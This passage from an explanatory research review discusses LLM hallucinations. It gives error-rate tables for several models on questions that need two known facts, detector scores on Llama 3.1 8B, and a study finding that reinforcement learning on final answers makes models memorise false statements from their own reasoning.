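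| Model and reasoning setting | Both facts known | Error rate, both known | Error rate, otherwise | Share of errors with both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 76% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 86% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 60% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 79% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 97% | 2.0% | 19.1% | 78% |
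| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 98% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 86% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 87% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53% |

The last column overstates how often models fail to use what they know. Gemini's 80% is high mainly because it knew both facts for nearly every question. Knowing both facts lowered the error rate in every case, and more reasoning sharply reduced the remaining errors for Claude and DeepSeek. When the researchers included both scientists' profiles in the prompt, every model answered at most 3.4% of the questions incorrectly.

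Hu and colleagues explain the errors as competition between the right line of inference and a shortcut that was more common in the training data:

P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ [π(shortcut) / π(right path)] × [P(wrong | shortcut) / P(right | right path)]

Here π stands for how common each association was in training. If the shortcut was ten times as common and the two paths are equally reliable, the wrong answer should be about ten times as probable as the right one. But the derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two paths, so it largely assumes that the model ignores the deciding fact. The researchers also couldn't measure the training frequencies for the models they tested.

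A preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous in 61% of the questions, yet every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suspect that specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, matter more than fame.

They also tested detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. For questions where the model knew both facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52, the ICR probe 0.57 and SAPLMA 0.67. A linear probe similar to Aiersilan's did best of the four, with 0.73. A checker that could read both scientists' profiles scored 0.93.

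These scores are close to those for associated hallucinations, but in this task the model chooses between two supplied names. Sampled answers therefore can't differ much, which puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage. The errors may also come from comparing the candidates, so they can't show whether the model failed to recall an individual fact.

### Can an invented fact become a stored one?

An unassociated hallucination might later become an associated one if the model learns its own false statement. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) provides evidence for part of this process. It studies reinforcement learning in which a model reasons in writing before it answers but is rewarded only for the final answer. If the answer is right, training also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. For example, a model might write that Mount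 Everest is in Arizona before correctly naming it as the highest mountain.

The researchers collected such statements from six Qwen and Olmo models and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false fact as one of the options. They measured memorisation as

score = average recall after the update − recall just before it

where recall is the share of questions on which the model picks the false fact. Across the models and two datasets, this share rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For false statements from questions the models never trained on, it rose by 0.17 points.

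Retracting a false statement did not prevent a model from memorising it. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points from those for other false statements. Memorisation was generally stronger for harder questions, possibly because this training method rewards each correct response more when few are correct. The models also became less likely to choose "none of the above", by 7.23 points on average. Recall generally persisted through a second round of training.

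This is good evidence that training can strengthen a model's preference for a falsehood it produced itself, but weaker evidence that the falsehood becomes a stored fact about its subject. The effect is small, and as Atmakuru and Goyal point out, a model that picks a false option might not give that answer when it writes freely. They also found that the false statements became more probable after training, so the result is less likely to depend only on the multiple-choice format. But a model may have had some tendency to make a false statement before training reinforced it.

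Atmakuru and Goyal did not test whether the memorised statements became harder to detect. One could test this by asking the same question before and after training, blocking attention to the subject each time to measure how much the answer depends on it, and running the detectors on both answers. If the same false answer depended more on the subject after training and had lower risk scores, training would have turned an unassociated hallucination into an associated one.
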